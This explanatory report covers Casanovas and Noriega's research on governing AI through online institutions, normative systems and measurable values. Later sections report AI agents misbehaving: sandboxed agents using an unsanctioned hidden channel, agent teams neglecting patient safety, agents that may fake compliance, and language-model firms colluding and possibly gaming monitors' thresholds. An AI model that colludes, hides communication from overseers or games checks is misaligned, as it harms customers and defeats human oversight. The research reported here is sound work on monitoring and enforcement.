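# Pompeu Casanovas and Pablo Noriega on ethical online institutions and normative systems

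## The collaboration and the problem of governing autonomous machines

Pompeu Casanovas is a philosopher of law, and Pablo Noriega is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC). Together they study how rules that respect law and ethics can govern places where people and software interact, such as an online market or a benefits office that runs on algorithms. They draw on research into normative systems, which are sets of rules together with the means of applying them. They also draw on work on online institutions, which are software environments that set and enforce the rules for every interaction inside them. Their work belongs to AI governance and overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

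### Who wrote what

Casanovas and Noriega have worked together since at least the mid-2000s. The digital bookshop Torrossa lists their joint introduction to a 2007 volume on legal knowledge and electronic agents, which grew out of a workshop in Granada in May 2005.

Their main joint texts date from 2022 onward. The broadest is Noriega and Casanovas's chapter "La gobernanza de los sistemas artificiales inteligentes" ("The governance of intelligent artificial systems") in Velarde Hermida and Martín Serrano's (2022) collection on social change, *Mirando hacia el futuro*. In *Dilemmas in legal governance*, Casanovas and Noriega (2022) set out the hard choices facing anyone who wants to build legal rules into software. Casanovas and Noriega (2023) discussed similar topics more briefly in the Mexican periodical *Nuevos Diálogos*, and Casanovas (2025) included the dilemmas in Catalan in *Ètica i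 ecosistemes jurídics*.

Casanovas explains that the Mexican article was written first, although it was published after the English one. The National Autonomous University of Mexico had invited it. The English article is a fuller second version, and the Catalan chapter is a translation of the English. The four publications therefore contain two arguments, one about autonomy in the 2022 chapter and one about dilemmas in the other three. Casanovas and Noriega also edited, with three colleagues, the proceedings of a 2022 workshop on AI governance, ethics and law.

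Much of the technical work comes from Noriega and other colleagues. He developed the account of online institutions with Harko Verhagen, Julian Padget and Mark d'Inverno, and Casanovas is not an author of the papers on it. The same four developed conscientious design, a method for building stakeholders' values into online institutions. *Design Heuristics for Ethical Online Institutions*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, proposes eleven heuristics for making values operational. The WIT model, which describes an online institution as a piece of the world, a set of rules and a technology, also comes from Noriega's group.

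On the legal side, Casanovas himself developed the "meta-rule of law", a framework for protecting rights across many sources of norms. With Ugo Pagallo and Robert Madelin, he developed the "middle-out" approach, which places regulation between state command and self-regulation. *Anchoring Institutions*, a Springer volume edited by Casanovas and Josep Joan Moreso, was to bring the two lines of work together, with a chapter by Noriega's group. The group still listed the book as in press in 2023, and its publication remains unconfirmed.

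### The basic terms

An online market for second-hand furniture is an example of a multi-agent system, a system in which several agents, human or software, act and affect one another. Its agents are the buyers, the sellers and the bidding programs that some of them use. A norm is a rule that permits, requires, forbids or discourages an action, or sets its consequences, such as "Ship within three days or refund the buyer." The market's norms, together with its moderators and the code that suspends late sellers, form a normative system, which is a set of norms, with the means of applying them, that governs the conduct of agents.

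A value is something people care about and use to judge one outcome better than another. Honesty and a quick sale are both values in the furniture market, and they can conflict.

The value alignment problem, posed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is the challenge of building AI systems whose behaviour is provably aligned with human values. Suppose a seller tells a bidding program to get the highest price, and the program learns to post fake rival offers. It has followed its instruction, but in a way an honest seller would find unacceptable. Requiring proof makes the challenge much harder, because it is not enough that a program has behaved well so far.

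### Why autonomy

Noriega and Casanovas start their 2022 chapter from a paradox that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. When a disruptive technology first appears, people struggle to foresee its effects. By the time they understand it properly, it may be too late to correct the problems it causes. Noriega and Casanovas see AI in this position. The discipline has matured over sixty years, computing power is cheap, and the public does much of its business online, so AI's effects are spreading before anyone fully understands them.

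Casanovas and Noriega argue that AI differs from earlier disruptive technologies, such as agriculture and printing, because it produces artefacts whose behaviour can be called rational. Such artefacts can compete with human reasoning, replace it, trivialise it or misread it. They propose that the key ingredient is autonomy, which they define loosely as a capacity to decide independently of others.

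This autonomy is delegated. In law and economics, a principal, such as a homeowner, authorises someone else, such as an estate agent, to decide and act within certain conditions. With AI the delegate is a computational entity, and the authors stress that, unlike with a human delegate, somebody has always designed and engineered its autonomy. If AI's good and bad effects stem from delegated autonomy, escaping Collingridge's trap requires governing that autonomy, and this can start with how it is engineered.

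The claim that autonomy is the key is the weakest part of the argument. Noriega and Casanovas postulate it, in their own word, without arguing for it at length. They also concede that a good part of the worry about AI concerns negligence, clumsiness and malice among the people who build and use it. Casanovas, writing in 2025, worries about the concentration of computing power and data in a few firms, the energy that AI consumes, and the hidden manual labour behind it. A program that decided nothing by itself could raise all of those problems. Their narrower claim, that autonomy creates risks that the safeguards for older technologies do not cover, is easier to defend.

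### Five levels of delegation

Noriega and Casanovas sort artificial systems into five levels. With each step up, people delegate more and have a harder time governing the result.

At level 1 they delegate a bounded task. The system makes decisions within one part of a process that people have already defined, and within a known range of situations. Examples include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, machine translation and software that helps read medical images. The decision model may be unintelligible, but the task is narrow enough to check objectively whether the system does it well, so ordinary oversight should in principle work.

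The governance problem at this level is excessive delegation, in which people let the system decide more than its builders equipped it to decide. The main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. It has been used for more than a million assessments since 1998. Users ignored biases in the underlying data, and some judges let the score decide parole even though the algorithm leaves out mitigating circumstances. The problem takes a different form in Amazon's distribution centres, where the order-management system suits the robots that move the goods but neglects the physical needs of the people who work alongside them.

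Level 2 systems pursue a mission. An airline's scheduling system, for example, picks routes, plans maintenance, assigns gates and seats, and sets discounts to serve one predetermined goal. When something goes wrong, responsibility is hard to assign because many subsystems and people contributed, and nobody can easily calculate each one's share. Opacity makes this harder, since some components use techniques such as deep learning that are hard to explain, and others are protected as trade secrets. The system may also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. The authors illustrate this with Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that destroys the planet to make paper clips.

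Level 3 includes different kinds of systems, and the authors admit that its border with the lower levels is blurred. Some systems qualify because they combine human and machine intelligence. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, splits a job into small pieces, has people online do them, and reassembles the answers. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, qualifies because it can retrain itself for other tasks of equal complexity using the same architecture. Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, qualifies because its field of competence is open-ended.

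The governance problems differ accordingly. Where crowds of people do part of the thinking, the difficulties of levels 1 and 2 remain, and there are further questions about the participants' privacy, security, fair treatment and representativeness. Where the domain is open, nobody can set the limits of the delegation in advance. The authors name no separate problem for flexibility like AlphaZero's.

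Level 4 covers systems that perform socially complex actions in the real world and to which one might, at some level of abstraction, attribute moral agency. The examples are self-driving cars, care robots and the 2020 language model GPT-3, which the chapter misprints as "GMT-3". Level 5 is general intelligence, the ability to perform any task with the depth and generality a human could reach. The authors take this to include human-like consciousness, with will and moral judgement. They doubt that it is feasible and doubt even more that it is desirable. They offer no governance analysis for either level, which is unfortunate because the AI agents of 2026 mostly belong in the upper half of the scale.

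### The ladder and the agents of 2026

A user might ask an agent, in plain words, to arrange a trip to Lisbon on a budget. The agent searches, compares, writes to a hotel and pays. It has a mission, as at level 2, and runs on a general language model with no fixed domain, as at level 3. But level 4 is probably the best single answer, because the agent also spends real money, deals with strangers and handles tasks its designers never listed, and the authors placed GPT-3 at level 4 because of that last ability.

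If the agent lost its email and payment access and the same model only sorted incoming complaints, it would drop to level 1. The level depends on how the model is used, so a regulator who assigned levels to models would get many of them wrong.

A deeper difficulty is that the ladder measures several things at once, which makes it weak as a scale, though it is still useful as a list of governance problems. Levels 1 and 2 measure how much people delegate. Level 3 adds architecture and who does the thinking, so Mechanical Turk, which leaves the judgement to humans, ranks above an airline scheduler that decides far more by itself. Level 4 adds the social setting, and level 5 adds consciousness.

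It also ranks single systems, but many agents now work in teams. Casanovas describes agentic AI as multi-agent systems in action, with more autonomy and adaptability than before. The 2022 chapter treats groups separately and points out that the human participants in a hybrid system already have level 5 autonomy, whatever the software can do. Anyone who governs such a system therefore has to deal with fully autonomous agents from the start.

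On level 5 machines, Casanovas and Noriega wrote in a footnote to their 2023 article that "we know" general AI, if it comes, will be long in coming. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. These results remove the grounds for certainty that general AI is far away, though they don't establish that a machine can do every task a human can. By 2025 Casanovas was asking whether general AI would arrive or was a chimera, and he left the question open.

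Part of the trouble is that the definition of level 5 combines competence with consciousness. A machine that matched people at every task but felt nothing would have no clear place on the scale, even though governments would still have to deal with it.

Casanovas also warns against reading too much into the word "autonomous", because a system can learn and produce results nobody foresaw without governing itself. He cites his colleague Ramón López de Mántaras's view that more complex systems depend more heavily on human management, design and context. That seems right, but dependence does not ensure control, since a system can rely on its operators for data and upkeep and still do things they fail to notice in time.

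### Three strategies, and where to put the values

Noriega and Casanovas describe three responses. The first addresses people through manifestos, public policy, research priorities and better training for engineers. The second gives designers guidance so that human values enter their decisions from the start. The third and most radical, Russell's challenge, uses AI itself, by building autonomous systems that decide and behave in line with human values, and ideally can be shown to do so.

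Casanovas and Noriega think ethics is the only form of regulation that commands a worldwide consensus on fundamental values, but that companies can exploit it to avoid binding regulation. They cite former members of an MIT ethics laboratory, who complained that talk of "ethical AI" suited Silicon Valley's efforts to escape legal enforcement.

People who act on principle can also suffer for it. Vanessa Teague and her colleagues at the University of Melbourne took eight hours to re-identify people in a supposedly anonymous Australian health database, which exposed two and a half million records. They reported the flaw to the government in good faith. According to the authors, the health department then pressured the university, and Teague resigned. Even when nobody resists, a principle such as fairness is hard to turn into code.

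The authors distinguish two approaches for engineers who want to program values in, which they regard as complementary. The first puts the values into the agent by giving it a decision model that includes ethical considerations, so that its choices are demonstrably consistent with those values. The second puts them into the agent's environment by regulating the space in which agents interact so that the values are satisfied.

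In the furniture market, the first approach means building a bidding program that will not post fake offers. The second means requiring a verified deposit with every bid, which makes fake offers expensive however the program works. Online institutions use the second approach. Noriega's group assumes that the institution has no access to how its participants make decisions, and that some participants may be incompetent, be malicious, or answer to different principals.

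That is a realistic assumption about commercial AI agents, whose owners rarely open them to inspection, and it is the main attraction of the approach. The drawback is that the environment's rules protect buyers only inside the market. They would not stop a program from cheating buyers by telephone, whereas values built into the agent would still apply there if the engineering worked. Both approaches also require someone to define a value precisely enough to implement it, and then to determine objectively whether, and how far, the system satisfies it, which the authors call an arduous problem.

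According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Virgilio Almeida, Fernando Filgueiras and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça argue that agentic AI systems function as both institutions and actors. An agent that screens job applicants takes part in the hiring process and also sets the conditions every applicant has to meet. The three authors want several centres of oversight, with humans accountable for defining an agent's task and for how the agent carries it out.

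Noriega's group accounts for part of this by allowing software agents to work for the institution and enforce its norms. On that reading, "agent" and "environment" are roles, and one program can hold both. Whoever runs the hiring system then has to check both how the program treats applicants under the rules and what rules it imposes on them.

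## What makes a system an online institution

Rules placed in an environment protect people only if the environment applies them to everyone who enters. Noriega's group designed the online institution to meet that condition. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues defined it in 2023 in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*. They start from ordinary institutions such as auction houses, where people pursue a collective activity under fixed rules, and apply the same idea online.

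### The definition, feature by feature

Suppose an antique desk is for sale in an online auction. The highest bid is €200, each new bid must be at least €10 higher than the last, bidders must leave a deposit, and bidding closes at 8 p.m.

The auction is *open*, because bidders come and go and nobody knows beforehand who will take part. It is *hybrid*, because people and programs both bid. Noriega and colleagues don't require human participants; they include this feature because they assume the institution can't see how its participants decide. The auction is *situated*, because a real desk changes hands under contract law, as it would not in a simulation. And it is *online*, so bidders deal with the auction and with one another through software, where the rules can take effect.

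The auction is also *regulated*, meaning it declares and enforces constraints on every interaction. Finally, it is *state-based*. At any moment, a single set of facts, the institutional state, holds for every participant, and only recognised actions and events can change it. For example, a bid is an action, and the arrival of 8 p.m., which closes the sale, is an event that nobody performs.

Two further conditions complete the definition. Under the "dialogical stance", every institutional interaction is an illocutionary act, a message that does something by being made, like a promise, and it passes through the institution's interface. Pressing "bid €220" makes an offer, but saying "€220" aloud has no effect. Under the "observability stance", the state is always a finite set of observable facts, which can include the leading bid and the time left but not the seller's private regret. Measuring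 values from the state depends on this condition.

The state at time *t* is a point in a product of domains, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, where each domain is the range of values one fact can take. For the desk, three facts might be enough: the highest bid, the leading bidder, and whether bidding is open. An action is a partial function on these states, so it produces a new state from some of them and has no result for the rest. "Bidder 17 offers €220" turns (€200, bidder 9, open) into (€220, bidder 17, open). If the highest bid were already €215, or the sale had closed, the same click would change nothing.

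### One bid through world, rules and software

The WIT model describes this auction in three parts. W is the relevant piece of the world, including the desk, the bidders and their money. I is an abstract representation of that world together with the rules, and T is the technology that runs them. Six links connect the parts, one in each direction between each pair.

Two of the links apply before anyone bids. In *abstraction* (W to I), the designers decide that the account, the amount and the time matter and that the bidder's mood doesn't. In *specification* (I to T), they turn the rules into requirements for the programmers, such as "reject any raise below €10".

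Then a collector presses the button for €220. *Input* (W to T) carries the click into the software, which checks the amount and the deposit and records a new leader. The software thereby *implements* the rules (T to I), and the database entry counts as a valid bid. *Output* (T to W) puts €220 on every screen. *Grounding* (I to W) gives the bid its consequences in the world. If nobody bids more by 8 p.m., the collector owes €220 and the seller has to hand over the desk.

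Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, illustrate grounding with Uber, where a passenger's rating affects which drivers the system selects. They add that when a driver is about to arrive, the system ignores a customer's report through the app that the pick-up isn't happening.

The collector's bid had to satisfy two kinds of constraint, and I contains a model of each. The first model, Φ, covers how the relevant world works, including its physical limits. A bidder whose connection has dropped can't bid, even if the rules allow it. The second, Ψ, contains the artificial constraints. A bid of €205 is physically possible, and the software can receive it, but it has no institutional effect because it raises the price by less than the required minimum.

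Designers can impose the artificial constraints through regimentation, which means making it impossible to break a rule. For example, an auction can have no button for withdrawing a bid, though regimentation has its own dangers. Designers can instead allow withdrawal and take the deposit of anyone who withdraws.

Noriega and colleagues took parts of this design from theorists of institutions. The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts from institutional ones. *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, had already used his "counts-as" relation to connect W with I, so that a finger touching glass, for example, counts as a bid. The economist Douglass North treated institutions as artificial constraints, the rules of the game, and this idea became the "regulated" feature. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and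 computer science, contributed the view of an institution as an interface between individual decisions and a collective goal.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom contributed both an interest in how institutions fit into their society and a grammar for writing rules, called ADICO. Its five parts are the attribute (who), the deontic (must, may or must not), the aim (what), the condition (when) and the "or else". For example, "Winning bidders must pay within three days or else lose their deposit" has all five.

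### Three properties, and how systems fail without them

An institution is *cohesive* if the actions and events in its three parts match one to one, so that a change in one part appears as the corresponding change in the other two. Suppose an auction closes at 8 p.m. under the rules, but the server is set to the wrong time zone and closes it at 9. A bid at 8:30 then wins in the software but is void under the rules, so two people can claim the desk, each with support from part of the system.

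*Integrity* protects the institution from outside interference. It requires that only admitted agents get an interface, that the interfaces work correctly, that nothing corrupts the data, and that no information crosses the boundary unless the institution has requested, admitted or emitted it. A seller who uses a stolen account to bid up the price of the desk violates the first requirement, even if the rules are good and the code follows them exactly. A leak of other bidders' secret maximum offers violates the last.

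*Compatibility* requires the institution to fit the technology, law and social practice of the place where it operates. An auction could be cohesive and secure and still fail because courts won't enforce its sales, no payment service will connect to it, or local dealers prefer to settle prices in person. A new law that voids its contracts can also make it incompatible, even if the software hasn't changed.

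The definition requires absolute integrity, with "incorruptible" data and an "impervious" boundary. No large system on the internet achieves that, so it is more sensible to treat integrity as a matter of degree. But the definition provides no scale, so a designer can't tell how many leaks are too many.

### Norms, terms of service, and the cases of Uber and Amazon

Normative multi-agent systems are a broader category than online institutions. Delivery robots that learn to keep right in a corridor have a norm, and could even punish violators by blocking their path, without a common interface, an official state or control over who enters. An online institution needs all three. Noriega and colleagues regard explicit norms as one of several ways to meet the "regulated" condition.

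Terms of service aren't enough either. A classified-ads site can forbid counterfeits, but if the buyer and seller meet in a car park and pay in cash, the site has no record of whether a sale took place. It can delete an advertisement, so it may regulate its listings, but it can't apply a rule about sales because its state doesn't include them.

Noriega and colleagues name Uber and Amazon as commercial examples of online institutions. They don't check either against the definition in the 2023 paper, and leave the worked Uber example to their chapter for *Anchoring Institutions*.

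Amazon's marketplace fits the description of an online institution well. Sellers join and leave, many use pricing software, orders and refunds go through the site, and Amazon can suspend a seller who breaks the rules. The company as a whole does not fit, since much of what it does has nothing to do with governing interactions between agents.

Uber is harder to classify. It arguably meets the 2023 definition, which requires one state that is the same for every participant, because the company keeps a central record of trips. But the 2021 article also describes the state as accessible to all active participants. Uber doesn't meet that condition, because a rider can't see most of what the company knows about drivers, fares and other riders.

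The interface condition raises another difficulty, because people can deal with each other directly. In *The limits of uberization*, Lehdonvirta (2016) analysed the failure of Homejoy, a home-cleaning platform, and argued that buyers and sellers who deal repeatedly often abandon the platform. This is less likely on Uber, since most riders never meet the same driver twice, but a driver and a regular passenger can still arrange tomorrow's trip by phone.

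The manifesto contains an answer to this in its example of a television game where contestants form coalitions to cast a collective vote. Designers can regulate how the coalitions form, or they can regulate only the vote. By the same reasoning, a private taxi deal falls outside the institution. This saves the definition, but it makes the interface condition very easy to meet, because any platform controls whatever passes through its own interface. A more useful question is how much of the activity that matters passes through it. Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2015) accept that an institution may no longer be the gatekeeper, and propose "shadow institutions", in which a few matching rules create a basic formal structure alongside free conversation.

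Who draws the boundary matters too. In *From Matchmaking to Boundary Making*, Pujadas and Curto-Millet study Uber, including its court cases, and argue that deciding where a platform begins and ends is a political act that affects who is responsible for what. The WIT model lets designers choose the relevant part of the world (W). An owner could therefore leave drivers' working conditions out of W without violating the definition, and the rules would not cover them.

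Casanovas and Noriega's claim therefore holds for Amazon's marketplace and, on the looser reading of a common state, for Uber. A system can meet every part of the definition and still enforce unfair rules, so this is not an ethical endorsement of either company.

### When AI agents share an environment

A shop that admits customers' AI agents easily fits the definition. Problems arise when agents can communicate through other channels. Two bidding programs that fix a price by email defeat the purpose of the auction, even though they leave its software intact. A hidden channel inside the environment does more damage because agents can then bypass the interface and pass along information that nobody admitted, which also breaks the integrity condition.

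Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the evaluator METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 separately sandboxed OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned channel.

Groups of agents can also go wrong when they cooperate as intended. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. A manager split the team's work among eight coders that had no direct contact with one another. They repeated this with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

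In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, or $1,080 per patient on average. Each run therefore showed which goal the agents had favoured.

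Teams favoured the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat only partly helped some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to publish a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Averaged over the models, the specification alone raised the team's detection rate by 15 points, the lead alone by 26, and the two together by 32.

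Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to notice harm, and to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. The specification barely affected these differences, and the researchers infer that it worked by making each coder more cautious.

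The same remedy worked best on a second task, in which a news recommender had to trade views against misinformation. The gap on this task was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate election sentiment. Adding an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the ethics score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above that of the single agent.

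These teams weren't online institutions, because their membership was fixed, their rules were mostly instructions in prompts, and a fellow agent enforced them. But the safety lead closely resembles the norm-enforcing software agents that Noriega's group allows an institution to employ. On the sepsis task, giving one agent the authority to enforce the rules helped more than publishing them did. All the agents were cooperative Claude models, so it's unknown whether a safety lead could handle a colleague that was trying to get around it.

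### Institutional AI and the simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable agent may fake compliance or ignore its instructions when it would gain by breaking them, so safety should rest on institutions that operate outside the agents while they run. A public "manifest" contains the rules, and a "governance graph" lists each agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A program called the Oracle checks the public record for violations, and another called the Controller applies the sanctions.

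The framework also uses Ostrom's grammar, in which the "or else" is the sanction for breaking a rule. A prompt that forbids collusion has no such sanction, and the graph adds one. Pierucci and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on electronic institutions that Noriega co-wrote and a 2013 volume on normative systems that he co-edited, but none of the papers on online institutions. The framework's resemblance to online institutions probably comes from these shared sources.

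An online institution can refuse an invalid action at the interface, whereas Institutional AI lets the agent act and changes the action's payoff. In the companion experiment, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) express the aim as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers enforcement, and *S* is the expected cost of the sanction. If collusion earns a firm $300 a round and a sanction would cost it $1,200, enforcement has to be at least 25% likely. The condition looks too lenient if detection takes several rounds, because the firm collects the $300 in each one.

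They tested the idea in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made two products. Firms in this setting can collude without communicating if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival. This matters in practice because, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note, automated repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace.

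The experiment compared a market without rules, a market where the prompt banned collusion, and a market with the enforced institution. Fines ran from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum. Each version had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the level expected if each firm made its own best response to the other.

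| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had almost no effect overall, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the mean grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. The threat of sanctions alone was usually not enough, and the institution had to act in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

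The measurement is the weak point because the collusion grade is based on concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the Oracle checks. Firms could have learned to avoid the pattern that brings fines while still restricting output in other ways, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues concede that agents may game fixed thresholds. Average total profit fell from about $79,800 without rules to $66,800 under the institution, which is consistent with less collusion. But fines also reduce profit, so the drop doesn't show how much customers benefited.

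## How values become rules and measurements

Collusion could be measured in the simulated market because economic theory predicts what two competing firms would produce, but no theory predicts how fair or convenient a ticket office should be. To build those values into an online institution, designers have to decide what would count as evidence of them, and then which rules would produce that evidence. Noriega's group developed conscientious design to do both. In a 2021 article, Noriega and colleagues trace it to value-sensitive design, a tradition of bringing human values into software from the start, and to the architect Christopher Alexander and the quality-management theorist W. Edwards Deming.

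### Why values should be measurable at all

The group's running example is Easyrider, an imaginary online service where a railway sells train tickets through travel agencies. The agencies are programs and the passengers are people. To argue that such a service can have measurable values, Noriega and colleagues rely on four premises in their 2023 paper:

1. The institutional state is observable, as the definition of an online institution requires. Easyrider's state includes how many free seats the 9:00 train has and when each passenger bought a ticket.
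2. Values rank states. A passenger who values comfort prefers a carriage with free seats to a packed one.
3. Preferred states become goals. Designers pick states that rank high for a value and adopt them as targets.
4. Only recognised actions and events change the state. By enabling, encouraging, discouraging or forbidding actions, the institution influences which states come about.

If all four hold, designers can measure alignment with a value as a function of the system's state, an idea the group calls the "objective stance". They can also choose rules that steer the system towards better scores.

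For each goal *g*, a function *s*(*g*, *x*) scores every state *x*, and an aspiration level marks the lowest score that satisfies the goal. A second function combines the scores of all the goals that belong to one value, and a third combines the results across values. The effect of an action *a* on a goal is the change in its score, *s*(*g*, *a*(*x*)) − *s*(*g*, *x*). Selling one more ticket for a crowded train raises the score for revenue and lowers the score for comfort, so designers can see the size of the conflict.

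The weak point is the gap between the first two premises. People's values rank states of the world, but the function can use only the facts that the institution records. A passenger who values comfort also cares about the heating, but if Easyrider doesn't record the temperature, a freezing carriage and a warm one count as the same state. Noriega and colleagues list the objective stance as an assumption and give a rationale for it rather than a proof. They are right to treat it this way, because it holds for a value only to the extent that the designers have made the institution record the relevant facts.

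Noriega and colleagues also use Russell's phrase "provably aligned" in a much weaker sense, to mean that there is an informal but objective way of determining alignment, which need not involve a mathematical proof. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza say that they relax Russell's condition, and they leave strictly provable systems for later study.

A good score describes only the states Easyrider has already been through, but some rules come closer to a guarantee. For example, if the software stops an agency from trading until it posts a bond, the engineer can check that the restriction works before anyone buys a ticket.

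### From a word to a rule

The eleven heuristics are meant to help designers turn a value such as "flexibility" into something programmers can build. They organise the work into five tasks, which designers repeat for as long as the system runs.

The designers *choose* values by asking what each stakeholder ultimately wants and what guides them in pursuing it. They *interpret* each value as ends, the states of affairs that reflect the value, and means, the actions or objects that help produce those states. Then they *represent* the value in the system, where it can be a norm, an affordance (something the system lets users do), or information meant to influence users' decisions. They *measure* it by placing observable outcomes on a scale of satisfaction, which can be numerical or as crude as four labels from "unacceptable" to "very satisfactory". Finally, they *combine* the measurements into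 one judgement for each stakeholder, and then combine those judgements into one for the system.

Noriega and colleagues identify three direct stakeholders in every online institution. The owner commissions and operates it, the engineer builds and maintains it, and the users pursue their own goals in it. Easyrider's owner is the railway, and its users are the passengers and the travel agencies. The design starts from the owner's goals, and the engineer finds out what users value and writes the specification. Users' values take precedence in evaluating the running system, but the owner decides whether to release a new version.

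Three categories help the designers avoid overlooking a whole class of values:

- **Thoroughness** covers technical quality, such as correctness, reliability and security.
- **Mindfulness** covers people's needs and the system's effects on them, whether or not they use it. Privacy, accessibility and respect for users' attention belong here.
- **Responsibility** covers what the system and its surroundings owe each other, including liability, accountability and legitimacy.

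The borders between the categories are loose. In Easyrider, accountability falls under responsibility among the railway's values and under mindfulness among the passengers'. The group regards this flexibility as an advantage, and it does no harm in a checklist. But the categories can't settle a conflict between values. The passengers' wish for lower fares and the railway's wish for an adequate return on its investment are both mindfulness values.

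### Easyrider's thresholds

Two of Easyrider's values show the whole path from word to number.

| | Adequate return on investment | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Railway | Passengers |
| End | High occupancy | Last-minute purchases |
| Means | Attractive fares, easy purchasing, marketing | Later deadlines, ticket machines at stations |
| Representation | A procedure for adding carriages when needed | A norm allowing purchases and returns until five minutes before departure, plus the machines |
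| Observable fact | Share of seats occupied in a carriage | Share of tickets sold close to departure |
| Threshold | 60% to 80% | More than 10% |

The railway wants full trains, but it limits occupancy because passengers dislike trains that are too full. Representing a value can also create more work. Ticket machines help passengers who decide late to travel, but printed tickets may require new equipment to validate them, so the railway has to decide whether the convenience is worth the cost.

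Some values are harder to measure. The railway wants to support the United Nations' sustainable development goals, so Easyrider shows banners about the benefits of train travel and polls its customers to see whether they have noticed. Travel agencies want secure transactions, so Easyrider makes each agency post a bond and fines it for mishaps. An agency can measure its satisfaction by the fines it pays in a year.

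In the 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues check more than whether the thresholds are met. They also ask whether the rules achieve the agreed goals (effectiveness), whether other rules would do so with a better balance of costs and benefits (adequacy), and whether each stakeholder approves by its own standards (acceptability). Noriega and Plaza give an example from tourism in which the answers differ. A policy that requires three-star hotels to install water-saving devices can cut water use and please environmentally minded guests, but the owners who pay for the devices may object.

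### Two ticket rules, scored

Noriega and colleagues don't combine Easyrider's two thresholds into one score. The figures below, invented for this report, illustrate what happens when the two are combined.

Let *o* be the percentage of seats occupied and *f* the percentage of tickets sold late. The occupancy score is 1 − |*o* − 70|/10, which is 1 at 70% and 0 at the limits of 60% and 80%. The late sales score is (*f* − 10)/10, which is 0 at the 10% threshold. A negative score therefore means a missed threshold, as in the 2023 paper.

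Suppose rule A closes sales an hour before departure, while rule B allows purchases and returns until five minutes before. Under rule B, more people buy late, but more seats are also empty at departure.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 68% | 58% |
| Occupancy score | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Late sales | 6% | 12% |
| Late-sales score | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average, late sales weighted three to one | −0.1 | 0.1 |

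A ranks first with equal weights, but B ranks first if late sales count three times as much as occupancy. The ranking changes when late sales carry 62.5% of the weight. The trains and passengers are the same in both calculations, so the different result comes only from the choice of weights.

Despite its positive average, A also misses a threshold, because only 6% of its tickets sell late and the passengers asked for more than 10%. B misses the railway's minimum by two percentage points. A designer who insisted on every threshold would reject both rules, and one who compared only their worst scores would prefer B. All of these are defensible ways to combine the same measurements, and the objective stance gives no reason to choose one over another. Noriega and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to the stakeholders.

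### Disputes about the premises

**An indicator can meet its target even when the result is bad.** Suppose the booking site crashes every afternoon and recovers just before the evening trains leave. Late sales would rise above 10% without giving anyone more flexibility. Even an indicator that works may rest on a doubtful interpretation of the value. In the 2021 article, Noriega and colleagues describe a "fairness" norm at Uber that gives a rider the closest available car but favours cars with higher customer ratings. A driver whose low ratings reflect passengers' prejudice is unlikely to consider that fair.

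The group proposes continual revision, in which a dissatisfied stakeholder can ask for another observable fact to be tracked and for the means to influence it. Noriega and colleagues acknowledge that counting empty seats isn't enough, because a half-empty carriage is unpleasant when everyone is stuck at the back, so Easyrider could also score how people are seated. Revision works for faults that someone notices and can describe, but not for harms that leave no trace in the recorded state.

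Researchers can also try to infer what people value instead of asking them to agree on indicators, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The inferred values still depend on which choices the data include.

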